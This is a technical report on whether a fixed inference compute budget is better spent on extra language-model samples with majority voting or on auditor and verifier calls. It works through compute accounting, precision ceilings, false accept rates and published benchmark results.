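# Spending a Fixed Compute Budget on an Auditor or on More Worker Samples

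## The choice and how its cost is counted

Test-time compute is the computation a trained language model uses to answer a question. More of it tends to produce more correct answers. A system can let the model attempt the same problem many times and compare the answers, use a second model call to check an attempt, or let the model work longer on a single attempt. These all draw on the same hardware and money, so a system with a fixed budget has to choose between them.

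Take a budget of four model calls and a problem that the model solves 60% of the time, each attempt independent of the others.

The system could spend all four calls on attempts and submit the most common answer. Its accuracy then depends on whether the wrong attempts agree with each other. If they all give the same wrong answer, the right answer wins with three or more votes and half the time in a two-two tie, for an accuracy of 64.8%. If no two wrong attempts agree, the right answer wins with two or more votes and a quarter of the time with one, for an accuracy of 85.9%.

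Alternatively, the system makes two attempts and uses the other two calls to check each attempt once. Suppose the checker passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, and the system picks at random when both attempts pass or both fail. Both attempts are right 36% of the time, so the system submits a correct answer whatever the checks find. Exactly one is right 48% of the time, and the system submits it in four fifths of those cases. Overall, the system is right 74.4% of the time, which is better than the vote if wrong attempts give the same answer and worse if they give different answers.

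The last option is a single attempt with four times as much reasoning. Its result can't be predicted from the 60% figure, so it has to be measured.

### Workers, auditors and scorers

The *worker* is the model call or agent that attempts the task, and a *sample* is one complete attempt, drawn independently of the others. An *auditor* is a separate call or agent that judges a worker's output, though it may run on the same model as the worker. Papers also call it a verifier, checker or judge. *Majority voting*, or self-consistency, means drawing several samples and submitting the most frequent final answer. *Best-of-N* means drawing N samples and submitting the one that a scorer ranks highest.

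The *coverage* of a set of samples is the probability that at least one of them is correct, while *selected accuracy* is the probability that the answer the system submits is correct. Four samples of the problem above have a coverage of 97.4% (1 − 0.4⁴), well above what the vote achieves with the same samples. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) used a public release of 10,000 samples per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on the high-school competition problems of the MATH benchmark. Coverage reached 98%, but majority voting leveled off near 43%. On more than half of the problems, then, the samples included a correct answer but the vote submitted a wrong one, and an auditor could improve accuracy by selecting the correct answer instead.

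How much of that room the auditor can use depends on two rates. The *true accept rate* is how often it accepts a correct output, and the *false accept rate* is how often it accepts a wrong one. Both are needed because an auditor that accepts everything has a true accept rate of 100%. For realistic values, Iyengar used recorded verdicts from eight language-model judges on answers that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct gave to 500 MATH problems. A judge picked at random accepted 93.1% of the correct answers and 50.7% of the wrong ones. If these rates replace the invented 90% and 30%, the answer submitted after two samples and two audits would be right about 70% of the time.

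Best-of-N is a form of auditing rather than plain redundancy, because it has to rank the samples to choose one, and whatever ranks them is an auditor. Voting only needs a way to tell whether two final answers match. A comparison between best-of-N and auditing is therefore a comparison between two auditors, and the useful question is how much compute each scorer uses.

For code, the scorer may be a set of existing tests. Iyengar counts running them as zero compute, which is about right for model compute, though the project still had to execute 80,403 programs for one benchmark, and somebody had to write the tests. A trained reward model, a network that outputs a score instead of text, does use model compute, and the amount depends on its size. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) tried one with about 20 million parameters that takes the worker's internal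 states as input. The main auditor in the same paper, also a trained scorer, has 7 billion parameters, while the worker has 1.5 billion. A generative reward model, which Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) study in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, uses the most compute of the three kinds. It is a language model that writes out its reasoning about a sample before it gives a yes or a no. Since one such verdict is noisy, the system may average several on the same sample, and each takes roughly as much compute as a full model call.

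The decision is easy when the work can be checked with tests that use almost no compute. This report focuses on the harder case, where the auditor is about as large as the worker and writes about as much.

### Two claims in "checking is easier"

The usual argument for an auditor is that checking an answer is easier than producing one. "Easier" can mean that a check uses less compute than an attempt, or that a model judges answers more accurately than it produces them. Factoring is a persuasive example because both are true of it. Finding the prime factors of a large number takes a long search, but multiplying them back together is a quick and reliable check. Skimming a long proof also takes little compute, but it is unreliable. Rederiving the proof line by line is reliable but may use more compute than writing it did. Once a check uses as much compute as an attempt, the only remaining argument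 for an auditor is that the model judges answers more accurately than it produces them.

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) relates generating an answer to verifying one using oracles, imaginary devices that never make mistakes. A generation oracle takes a question and returns a correct answer, while a verification oracle takes a question and a response and returns whether the response is correct. If a question has exactly one correct answer, a generation oracle can be used to verify a response by calling it once and checking whether the response matches its answer. (If the answer has several equivalent forms, like 1/2 and 0.5, the procedure also needs a way to recognise them.) Someone who has only a verification oracle must find an answer by trying candidate strings one by one, and the number of tries can grow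 exponentially with the length of the question.

On a task with one correct answer, perfect checking takes at most one perfect solve and a comparison, and may take far less. Suppose instead that the solver is an ordinary model that is right 60% of the time. An auditor built from it solves the problem afresh and accepts the sample if the two answers agree. It accepts 60% of correct samples. It accepts no wrong samples if wrong answers never coincide, and 40% of them if they always do. Auditing two samples once each uses four calls and gives the right answer 74.4% of the time in the first case and 64.8% in the second. Four plain samples with a vote give 85.9% and 64.8%. The auditor does not come out ahead in either case, because the system keeps only its yes or no and discards the answer it produced. When both samples are wrong and both audits reach the right answer, the system cannot submit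 that answer.

An auditor that uses as much compute as another worker sample therefore has to do something other than solve the problem again, such as finding the step where the worker went wrong.

Generating a correct answer gets easier as correct answers make up a larger share of all possible answers, because the worker needs to find only one. The auditor, however, may have to judge a borderline case anywhere among the possible answers. Chandak and colleagues give the example of producing two graphs that are not isomorphic, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. Producing such a pair is easy, since graphs with different numbers of edges are never isomorphic, but nobody knows a fast method for deciding whether an arbitrary pair qualifies. Checking is hard when the boundary between right and wrong answers is complicated, and a large set of correct answers doesn't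 by itself make it so. For example, there are infinitely many odd numbers, but you can identify any of them by its last digit.

These results are about perfect devices. Chandak and colleagues compared solving and checking directly in real models, using Qwen3 models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions with up to ten options, and Qwen2.5 models on the hardest level of MATH. They measured solving by hiding the options and asking for a free answer, and checking by showing the model each option separately and asking whether it was the answer. The two accuracies were close, and the smaller models were worse at checking. This is evidence against a large natural advantage for the checker, but the scoring was harsh because a model got credit only if it accepted the right option and rejected every wrong one. With ten options, a model that judged each correctly 95% of the time would score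 only about 60% if its errors were independent. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, so we can't tell from these data whether the two abilities differ more in the frontier models of 2026.

Another result from the same paper may explain why checking feels so easy. When the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek v3 judged answers to MATH problems without a reference answer, its agreement with the true grades was 0.72, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the reference answer, its agreement rose to 0.98, and a Qwen3 model with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97. Grading is easy with a reference answer, but an auditor at test time doesn't have one.

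### Operations, samples and the cost ratio

The standard way to count compute starts from the rule of thumb that a language model with P parameters performs about 2P arithmetic operations for each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes. A call that writes T tokens therefore takes about 2PT operations, or about 16 trillion for an 8-billion-parameter model writing a 1,024-token solution.

Singhi and colleagues let one model play both roles. If a solution takes T_S tokens and an audit takes T_V, and the system draws S samples and audits each of them V times, the total is

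2P (T_S · S + T_V · S · V).

The *cost ratio* λ is the cost of one audit divided by the cost of one sample. With a single model in both roles it reduces to T_V / T_S. Dividing the total by 2P · T_S, the cost of one sample, leaves

C = S (1 + λV),

with one sample as the unit. Majority voting has V = 0 and costs S. The opening case of two samples with one audit each, at λ = 1, costs 2 × (1 + 1) = 4.

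The compute used for auditing is easy to underestimate because V counts audits per sample. With S = 8, V = 4 and λ = 2, the audited system uses 8 × (1 + 8) = 72 units of compute, of which 64 go to auditing. A vote over the same eight samples uses 8 units. The worker could make 72 attempts with the compute that the audited system uses.

When the auditor is a different model from the worker, the parameter counts no longer cancel, and λ becomes the auditor's parameters times its tokens, divided by the same product for the worker. A small auditor can therefore write at length and still have a λ below 1, while a large one has a λ above 1 unless its output is short.

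The values used for λ deserve some suspicion because they are ratios of maximum lengths, not typical ones. Singhi and colleagues set λ = 2 for their fine-tuned auditors because they allowed 2,048 tokens for an audit and 1,024 for a solution. They set λ = 1 for auditors that they only prompted, where the two limits were equal, and for QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, where both limits were 32,768 tokens. If a typical solution is 400 tokens long and a typical audit is 1,200, the true ratio is 3, and if those lengths are swapped, it is a third. For a frontier model of 2026 that reasons before every reply, λ could plausibly be above or below 1, and only measured lengths would show which.

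The longer attempt can be counted the same way, with two complications. An attempt with four times the tokens counts as four units under the 2PT rule, but the rule leaves out the compute used to attend to earlier text. That compute grows as the text gets longer, so the rule somewhat underestimates the compute long attempts use. The length also isn't fully under the user's control because, as Singhi and colleagues point out, reasoning models already check and backtrack within their own attempts, and it is hard to control from outside how much compute goes into this.

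### How the unit changes the exchange rate

An auditor has to read the work before judging it. Counting only output tokens leaves out the compute used for that reading, which can reverse the result of a comparison between using an auditor and drawing more worker samples.

The clearest numbers come from Fadeeva and colleagues, who used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct as the worker and a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the auditor. The auditor reads each solution and outputs only scores, which the system uses to weight each sample's vote. With five samples, the plain vote generated 2,928 tokens per problem and the weighted vote 2,964, so counting generated tokens leaves out the auditor's compute. The plain vote used an estimated 9.1 trillion operations and the weighted vote 52.0 trillion. The difference gives a λ of about 4.7, roughly the ratio of the two models' sizes.

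A plain vote over 25 samples used 44.6 trillion operations and 14,778 output tokens. It averaged 56.2% accuracy over five benchmarks, compared with 54.5% for the audited five. The audited five used four fifths fewer output tokens and gave up less than two points of accuracy, but they used more operations, so by that measure the larger vote was better on both compute and accuracy. Results also varied by benchmark. The audited five led by 78.0% to 76.5% on MATH, and the methods were level on OlympiadBench, a harder mathematics set. The larger vote led by two to five points on the science, commonsense and logic benchmarks. The auditor's training data included MATH training problems, so its lead there is weak evidence for auditors on unfamiliar work. The operation and token counts are also for MATH problems, and the ratio between the methods may differ on the other benchmarks.

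The same correction applies to auditors that write. Reading a token takes about as many operations as writing one, so an audit twice as long as the solution takes three units, one for reading the solution and two for writing the audit. This raises the total in the 72-unit example to 104. If the system stores the result of reading each sample and reuses it for all four audits, the total is 80.

Measuring cost in money changes the comparison again. Providers generally charge less for tokens a model reads than for tokens it writes, which favours auditors with short verdicts, and their prices tend to rise more slowly than model size. Iyengar accounts for the second effect by pricing a sample at its output tokens times the parameter count raised to a power γ. Setting γ to 1 gives compute, about 0.7 approximates market prices, about 0.5 approximates waiting time when larger models run on more chips,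 and 0 gives a flat price per token. If a 70-billion-parameter auditor and an 8-billion-parameter worker produce outputs of equal length, one audit is equivalent to 8.75 worker samples in compute, about 4.6 at γ = 0.7, about 3 at γ = 0.5, and exactly one at a flat price. An auditor that uses far too much compute to be worthwhile may therefore still be a reasonable purchase at a flat price per token.

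Iyengar found this kind of reversal in the related decision of which worker to sample from. The test used CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, with public tests as the auditor. Always using the strongest model was the best policy for γ of 0.5 or less and lost 0.9 percentage points at higher γ. Always using the model with the most accuracy per unit of cost was best at a flat price and lost 3.3 to 4.7 points at every other price. The prices come from the formula, not a provider's price list, so the reversal is more trustworthy than the exact prices at which it happens.

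Waiting time differs from all of these because samples can run in parallel. With enough hardware, four samples take as long as the slowest of them. Two samples with an audit each take two rounds, since an audit can't start until its sample is finished. The single long attempt takes four rounds. All three options use four units of compute, but a user would wait very different lengths of time for a reply. Iyengar's waiting-time setting adds up the time of every call, so it doesn't account for samples running in parallel. Singhi and colleagues leave latency to future work.

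Many published comparisons give each method the same number of samples, which makes auditors look better than they are. In the example above, voting and auditing both appear as "eight samples", although auditing uses nine times as much compute. The comparison doesn't show how well voting would do with the other 64 units. In the main experiment of Singhi and colleagues, an auditor matched voting with a quarter of the samples, but needed eight times the compute to match it once the audits were counted. When an audit uses as much compute as an attempt, the auditor should be compared with the extra attempts that compute would allow. Equal sample counts are a fair basis only where λV is close to zero, as with a test suite that already exists or a tiny scorer attached to a large worker.

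## What more samples buy, and where voting stops helping

The accuracy a system loses by giving up a sample for an audit depends on how much another vote would have helped. On some problems, another vote adds nothing or lowers accuracy.

In majority voting, the system draws several samples, with some randomness in the choice of words so that they differ. It then extracts the final answer from each, groups equal answers and submits the answer of the largest group. Some samples never reach a readable answer. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) leave these out of the vote in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, though generating them still uses compute.

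*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced the method as a replacement for a single attempt in which the model always writes its most probable next word. The method improved accuracy on all four models in that paper.

### Three votes on a two-answer task

Suppose a task has only two possible answers and each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others. A vote over three samples is right if all three are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3p²(1 − p) because any one of the three could be the wrong one. Together these give

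p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³.

At p = 0.6 the vote is right 64.8% of the time, and at p = 0.9, 97.2% of the time. At p = 0.3 it is right only 21.6% of the time, so the system would do better with a single sample. Subtracting p from the formula gives the gain over a single sample, p(1 − p)(2p − 1), which is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below. On a two-answer task, the gain from two extra samples is largest near p = 0.79, where it is 9.6 points.

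On a two-answer task, a fourth vote doesn't improve accuracy if the system breaks ties at random. It can only matter when the first three votes split two to one and the fourth creates a tie. If the right answer was ahead, which happens with probability 3p²(1 − p), a wrong fourth vote (probability 1 − p) turns a certain win into a coin flip. If the wrong answer was ahead, which happens with probability 3p(1 − p)², a right fourth vote (probability p) turns a certain loss into a coin flip. Both cases have probability 3p²(1 − p)², so the gain and loss cancel. By the same argument, any even number of votes is as accurate as one fewer. A system with four calls can therefore use the fourth for something else without losing accuracy.

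### The answer that voting converges to

With more votes, each answer's share approaches the probability that the model gives that answer, so the vote settles on the model's most probable answer. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) points out that accuracy on a single problem therefore tends to 1 if the correct answer is the most probable one and to 0 otherwise. With two possible answers, the threshold is p = 0.5, where p is the probability that a single sample is correct. *Odds Law* (2026) identifies this with Condorcet's jury theorem, by which enlarging a committee makes it more reliable if its members are right more often than not and less reliable if they are wrong more often than not. A majority of eleven votes is right 75% of the time at p = 0.6 and 8% of the time at p = 0.3.

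How fast the vote settles depends on the margin γ, the gap in probability between the most frequent answer and the runner-up. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that, with K votes and A possible answers, the vote misses the most frequent answer with probability at most

(A − 1) e^(−Kγ²/2).

The bound shrinks exponentially with the number of votes, but the exponent depends on the square of the margin, so halving the margin requires four times as many votes. For a 60–40 split between two answers, the bound guarantees 95% reliability after 150 votes, but it is loose, and about 65 votes are enough in practice. For a 51–49 split, both numbers are about a hundred times larger.

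Over a whole benchmark, voting accuracy therefore levels off at the share of problems on which the model's most frequent answer is correct. This is usually higher than the average accuracy of a single sample. *Best-of-∞* (2025) plots voting accuracy for the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B on four datasets and reports that, with a few exceptions, it rises with the number of samples.

### Wrong answers that scatter and wrong answers that coincide

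When a task has more than two possible answers, the right one can win with well under half of the votes. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time, a large vote is almost always right when seven wrong answers get 10% each, but almost always wrong when one wrong answer gets 40%. Even a three-sample vote is right 36.3% of the time if the wrong answers all differ, compared with 21.6% if they are all the same.

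The usual case for voting assumes that errors scatter, because there are many ways to go wrong and correct reasoning leads to one place. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how far this holds by calculating the probability that two wrong samples of the same problem give the same answer. If n samples are wrong and n_a of them give the wrong answer a, this collision index is

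C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1)),

summed over the wrong answers. Six wrong samples that split four to two have an index of 14/30, or 0.47.

The main comparison used Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, which can answer with or without writing out a chain of reasoning. The weights are the same in both modes, so differences in training can't explain the result. With eight samples per problem on five benchmarks, reasoning raised the index in all ten comparisons. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the index rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model. The models also get fewer problems wrong when they reason, and the problems they still miss could be those with a tempting wrong answer. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems that both modes got wrong at least twice, and the index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems.

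A reasoning model's errors are harder to outvote, but there are fewer of them. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were correct fell from 37% to 14% with reasoning on. On MATH-500, going from one sample to eight removed about a quarter of the remaining errors, both in the study's four reasoning setups and in its four without reasoning, a modest gain for eight times the compute. Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting votes by the model's own confidence on eight model setups and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations beat the plain vote after correction for the number of tests.

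Voting has fewer errors to correct when the model is stronger. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, drew five samples for each of 1,037 questions from past US law school admission tests. For GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, all five samples agreed on 92% to 95% of the questions, and voting improved on the first sample by 0.7 to 1.7 points. GPT-5's first sample missed 28 questions, and the vote corrected 18 of them without making any correct answer wrong, which doesn't quite fit Ku's conclusion that the errors of such models are deterministic.

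Even these small gains may be partly luck. Ku also ran each model once in a separate experiment, and for four of the five the vote beat that single run by 0.2 points or less. Samples from a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 were unanimous on only 35% of questions, and voting raised its score by 3.9 points, correcting 98 answers and making 58 correct ones wrong. All of these models predate the frontier models of late 2026, which probably have even less room to gain on a test like this, so harder tasks would be more informative.

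### Uneven difficulty and the gap below coverage

Average accuracy is a poor guide to how much more samples will help, because problems differ in difficulty. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answers the MATH problems correctly in 27% of attempts. If every problem were equally hard, ten samples would include a correct answer with probability 1 − 0.73¹⁰, or 96%. Iyengar instead uses each problem's measured solve rate and gets a coverage of 61%. Coverage is lower because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems, and even ten attempts at those rarely produce a correct answer.

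In the extreme case where a model solves half of the problems 54% of the time and the other half never, its average success rate per sample is 27%, but its coverage can't exceed 50% however many samples it draws. The extra samples mostly go to problems it has already solved or can never solve.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) produced the samples behind these figures in *Large Language Monkeys*, which started much of the work on how coverage grows. They found that for many models and tasks the logarithm of coverage roughly follows a power law in the number of samples k, log c ≈ a·kᵇ, where a and b are constants fitted to the data. This is surprising at first, because the chance that k independent attempts all fail on a problem with solve rate p is (1 − p)ᵏ, which shrinks exponentially. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), as Iyengar summarises it, attributes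 the power law to a heavy-tailed spread of solve rates. A benchmark contains enough problems with tiny but nonzero rates that new ones keep being solved as the number of samples increases.

Voting gains almost nothing from those late successes, because an answer that appears once in a thousand samples never wins. Brown and colleagues found that coverage on MATH rose from 82.9% to 98.4% between 100 and 10,000 samples. Over the same range, the largest improvement from voting or a reward model was from 40.5% to 41.4%, about one percentage point for a hundred times the compute. That plateau is close to the 43% that Iyengar found with the same samples.

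Even a good auditor probably couldn't close the whole gap between the vote and coverage. Coverage on MATH counts any sample with the right final answer, including lucky guesses. Brown and colleagues report that Pythia-160M, a tiny model that gets 0.27% of its attempts on MATH right, reaches 57% coverage with 10,000 samples for each problem. Many of those correct answers are presumably lucky guesses, and an auditor that reads the reasoning would have good grounds to reject them.

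When a reliable test exists, it closes the gap between generating a correct answer and selecting it. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues that come with tests, Brown and colleagues raised the share of issues solved by DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct from 15.9% with one sample to 56% with 250.

Many samples go to problems where they change nothing, so a system can also vary the number of votes per problem. *PETS* does this with a short warm-up stage that estimates each question's properties before dividing the budget, and reports significant improvements across various datasets. Voting then reaches its limit with less compute, but the limit doesn't change.

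### When voting hurts most problems

On hard questions, the most frequent answer is often wrong. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) tested this on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level, four-option questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Bahuguna drew 64 samples per question from two small open-weight models without built-in reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, and counted a question as harmed by voting if a vote over 64 samples was less likely to be right than a single sample. Bahuguna formed the hypotheses on 47 questions and registered them before testing the other 151.

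Voting harmed 56.6% of all the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains were larger than the losses. A question that the model solves 20% of the time loses 20 points when a wrong answer wins the vote, while one where the right answer leads with 40% gains 60. The count also treats a fall from 2% to zero as harm. The share of questions harmed therefore makes voting look worse than it is when the goal is overall accuracy, and Llama was barely above the 25% that random guessing would give. Stronger evidence against voting is that Qwen's average on the 151 test questions was 31.8% with either one sample or 64.

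Choosing the best number of votes for each question with hindsight would make accuracy much higher, at 48.6% for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama, although Bahuguna estimates that this overstates the realistic figures by several points. The study tested an agreement gate as a way to recover some of that gain. The gate draws eight samples and submits their most common answer if at least three quarters of them agree. Otherwise it votes over 64. It reached 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, practically the same as always voting over 64, but used only 63% and 71% as many samples.

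Agreement was a weak sign of correctness. When at least three quarters of Qwen's samples agreed, their answer was right 52.5% of the time. For Llama it was right 28.6% of the time, slightly less often than when its samples agreed least. A second gate, based on the model's average uncertainty per word, also failed. The answer is only one of some 600 words and word pieces in that average, so the average mostly measures how fluent the prose is.

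Bahuguna first blamed both failures on confidence that doesn't track correctness, then withdrew that explanation and left the agreement gate's failure unexplained. The gate's design may partly explain it, since the gate can only reproduce the full vote with fewer samples. When the samples agree strongly, eight votes and 64 votes nearly always give the same answer, so the gate rarely changes the result. When they disagree, the gate calls for the full vote, even on questions where a popular wrong answer will win and a single sample would have had a better chance.

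Althoubi's explanation is instead that reasoning concentrates the errors that agreement would need to expose. That may matter for reasoning models, but it can't explain a failure in two models without a reasoning mode.

Stronger models also repeat their mistakes. Bahuguna cites work by Zhang and colleagues (2026) in which GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about nine in ten financial questions correctly. The test reworded each question without changing its meaning, rather than drawing new samples of the same question. For 60% of the errors, the answers were at least 80% consistent across the rewordings, and in more than three quarters of those cases they were identical in every version. More votes are unlikely to correct errors like these. Bahuguna suggests looking for a signal from outside the model's own samples, such as a trained verifier.

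## What an auditor buys, and how its errors cap the gain

An auditor judges each sample separately, so unlike a vote, it can pick out a correct answer that appears only once in eight samples. How often it succeeds depends mostly on how often it accepts wrong answers.

### From accepted samples to a success rate

The simplest audited system draws N samples, audits each once and submits one of the accepted samples at random. If the auditor rejects them all, the system submits nothing, which counts as a failure. Iyengar gives an exact formula for this system's accuracy on a single problem.

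Let p be the probability that a sample is correct, τ the true accept rate and f the false accept rate. A sample is both correct and accepted with probability a = τp. It is accepted, rightly or wrongly, with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). Since the samples come in random order anyway, submitting the first accepted sample is as accurate as submitting a random one. The system then succeeds on its i-th sample if the auditor rejected the i − 1 samples before it and the i-th is correct and accepted, which has probability (1 − s)^(i−1) · a. Adding this up over N samples gives

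success = (a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The factor in brackets is the probability that the auditor accepts at least one sample, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The factor a/s is the share of accepted samples that are correct. Because a/s doesn't depend on N, the system's accuracy approaches a/s, the *precision ceiling*, but never exceeds it.

If a worker solves a problem 30% of the time and an auditor accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, then a = 0.27, s = 0.27 + 0.21 = 0.48, and the ceiling is 0.27/0.48, or 56.25%.

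| Samples | Coverage | Accuracy after auditing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 27.0% |
| 2 | 51.0% | 41.0% |
| 4 | 76.0% | 52.1% |
| 8 | 94.2% | 55.9% |
| No limit | 100% | 56.25% |

With one sample, auditing lowers accuracy because the auditor rejects a tenth of the correct answers and the system has no other answer to submit. Submitting a rejected sample when none is accepted, as in the four-call example at the start of this report, recovers this loss but adds only 0.4 points at four samples. Each additional sample closes 48% of the remaining distance to the ceiling, so the system gets most of the possible gain by the fourth.

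A system that stops at the first accepted sample has the same accuracy and uses less compute. With a limit of four, it draws and audits 1.9 samples on average in this example.

### Why false accepts matter more than false rejects

The ceiling is easier to understand in odds. The odds that an accepted answer is correct are the odds before the audit multiplied by τ/f:

a/(s − a) = p/(1 − p) × τ/f.

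In the example, odds of 3 to 7 become 9 to 7. With the average accept rates of the eight MATH-500 judges described earlier (93.1% and 50.7%), an audit multiplies the odds by only 1.84, so the ceiling would be 44% on a problem that the worker solves 30% of the time.

If f is zero, the ceiling is 100% for any auditor that accepts at least some correct answers. Rejecting correct answers then only increases the number of samples needed. If f is above zero, the ceiling falls as correct answers become rarer. For a worker that solves a problem 2% of the time, an auditor that accepts every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones has a ceiling of 29%, because wrong answers are so much more common.

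Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, found this asymmetry on sets of mathematics and programming problems where open-weight models succeed in 1% to 9% of attempts. Bae measured how much a system gains by directing attempts to problems that a related model has solved before. An auditor that wrongly rejected 20% of correct answers left the gain roughly unchanged, but one that accepted 2% of wrong answers removed about 40% of it, and one that accepted 5% removed almost all of it. An accepted answer ends the work on a problem, and over 16 attempts at a problem the model cannot solve, a 5% false accept rate produces at least one false accept 56% of the time. The gain in this study comes from choosing problems rather than from auditing, but the same arithmetic applies to any system that submits what its auditor accepts.

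Bae also tested trained reward models on the problems that Llama-3.1-8B solves less than 30% of the time, and most of the reward models barely separated correct samples from wrong ones. If that holds more widely, auditors are weakest on the problems where their false accepts do the most harm.

### Mixed difficulty and the price of a wrong answer

The formula applies to one problem at a time, and applying it to benchmark averages gives the wrong answer. Suppose again that a model solves half of the problems 54% of the time and never solves the other half. With the auditor from the example, the ceiling is 78% on the first half and zero on the second, or 39% overall. Putting the average solve rate of 27% into the formula would give 53%.

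On the unsolvable half, more samples only make the system more likely to submit something wrong. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this effect on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. The benchmark's own tests served as the auditor, and a larger set of tests, HumanEval+, determined which programs were correct. The share of submitted programs that were wrong grew with the number of attempts. The workers solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and the remaining tasks were more likely to end in a false accept.

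That matters when a wrong answer is worse than no answer. Stroebl and colleagues scored a correct program as a gain of 1 and a wrong one as a loss. When the loss was 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four of the Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models they tested, even without counting the compute used.

A single problem would have no such turning point. The expected value is the probability of submitting an answer times the value of an accepted answer, and only the probability changes with N. With a ceiling of 56.25%, attempting the problem is worthwhile for any number of samples, as long as the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 1.3 times the reward for a right one. The turning point arises because the system faces a mix of problems with different ceilings and can't tell which is which.

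### Submitting the top-scored sample

An auditor that returns a score also allows best-of-N, which submits the top-scored sample. As N grows, the winning score moves to the top of the range, so accuracy approaches the share of the very highest-scoring samples that are correct, and how well the auditor separates middling samples stops mattering.

Two invented auditors show how much can depend on this. Both score samples as high, medium or low.

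| Score | Auditor A, correct samples | Auditor A, wrong samples | Auditor B, correct samples | Auditor B, wrong samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Medium | 40% | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| Low | 10% | 70% | 10% | 70% |

If "high" and "medium" both count as acceptance, each auditor accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, as before, and the ceiling at p = 0.3 is 56.25% for both. Under top-score selection, however, Auditor A reaches 57% accuracy with four samples and approaches 68% as samples are added. Auditor B reaches 43% with four samples and then gets worse, because each added sample makes it more likely that some wrong answer gets a high score. Its accuracy approaches 30%, the same as that of a single unaudited sample.

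*ROC-N-Reroll* (Dorner et al., 2026) proves a general version of this. An auditor's ROC curve plots its true accept rate against its false accept rate at every acceptance threshold, and the curve's shape determines accuracy on a given problem. The paper concludes that results at low compute generally can't predict results at high compute, as with auditor B. It also finds that accepting or rejecting samples beats top-score selection at the same compute, and that both approach the same limit as compute grows. This fits the example if the threshold rises with the budget, because once auditor A accepts only high scores, its ceiling is 68% under either rule. The experiments used Qwen and Llama models on two mathematics benchmarks.

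Real scores can behave like either auditor. Iyengar compared selectors on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, using scores and verdicts released with *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026). That paper's method, Weaver, combines many reward models and judges into one score and gives more weight to those it estimates to be more accurate. On MATH-500, with 4 to 64 samples, the answer with the top Weaver score was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for a random accepted answer. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the top-scored answer was right only about 43% of the time, below the 46% to 49% achieved with a single judge call.

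Scoring one sample with Weaver can also take far more compute than producing it, because Saad-Falcon and colleagues used 33 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They then trained a model with 400 million parameters to imitate the combined score and report that it kept 98.7% of the full method's accuracy. Where such a small imitation works, checking once again adds almost no compute.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests top-score selection on much stronger workers. GPT-5.5 made five attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench V2, a set of long command-line tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash compared them. Accuracy rose from 83.1% for a single attempt to 86.5%. A perfect selector would have reached 92.1%, so the auditor recovered a little over a third of the available gain. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the worker on simulated medical-record tasks, accuracy rose from 70.2% to 73.3%.

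Auditors can therefore still improve on a single attempt by a frontier model of 2026, but they may not be worth the compute they use. Kwok and colleagues normally score each pair of attempts eight times on each of three criteria, and their tournament needs at least nine comparisons for five attempts. A task with five attempts then takes at least 216 scorings, each of which requires reading two long records of an agent's work.

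Part of Kwok and colleagues' improvement comes from how they read the judge's score. A judge that writes down a whole number often gives two attempts the same score, which leaves the system no basis for choosing between them. This happened in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench. Kwok and colleagues instead average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, which removed the ties. In comparisons between a successful and a failed attempt, a single weighted score picked the right attempt 74.7% of the time and matched the average of sixteen whole-number scores. The method takes little compute where the provider exposes those probabilities.

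### Auditing the same output again

If one audit is unreliable, the system can audit each sample several times and take the majority verdict. If the verdicts are independent, the three-vote formula from the previous section shows that voting raises a true accept rate of 90% to 97.2% and lowers a false accept rate of 30% to 21.6%. At p = 0.3, this raises the ceiling from 56% to 66%.

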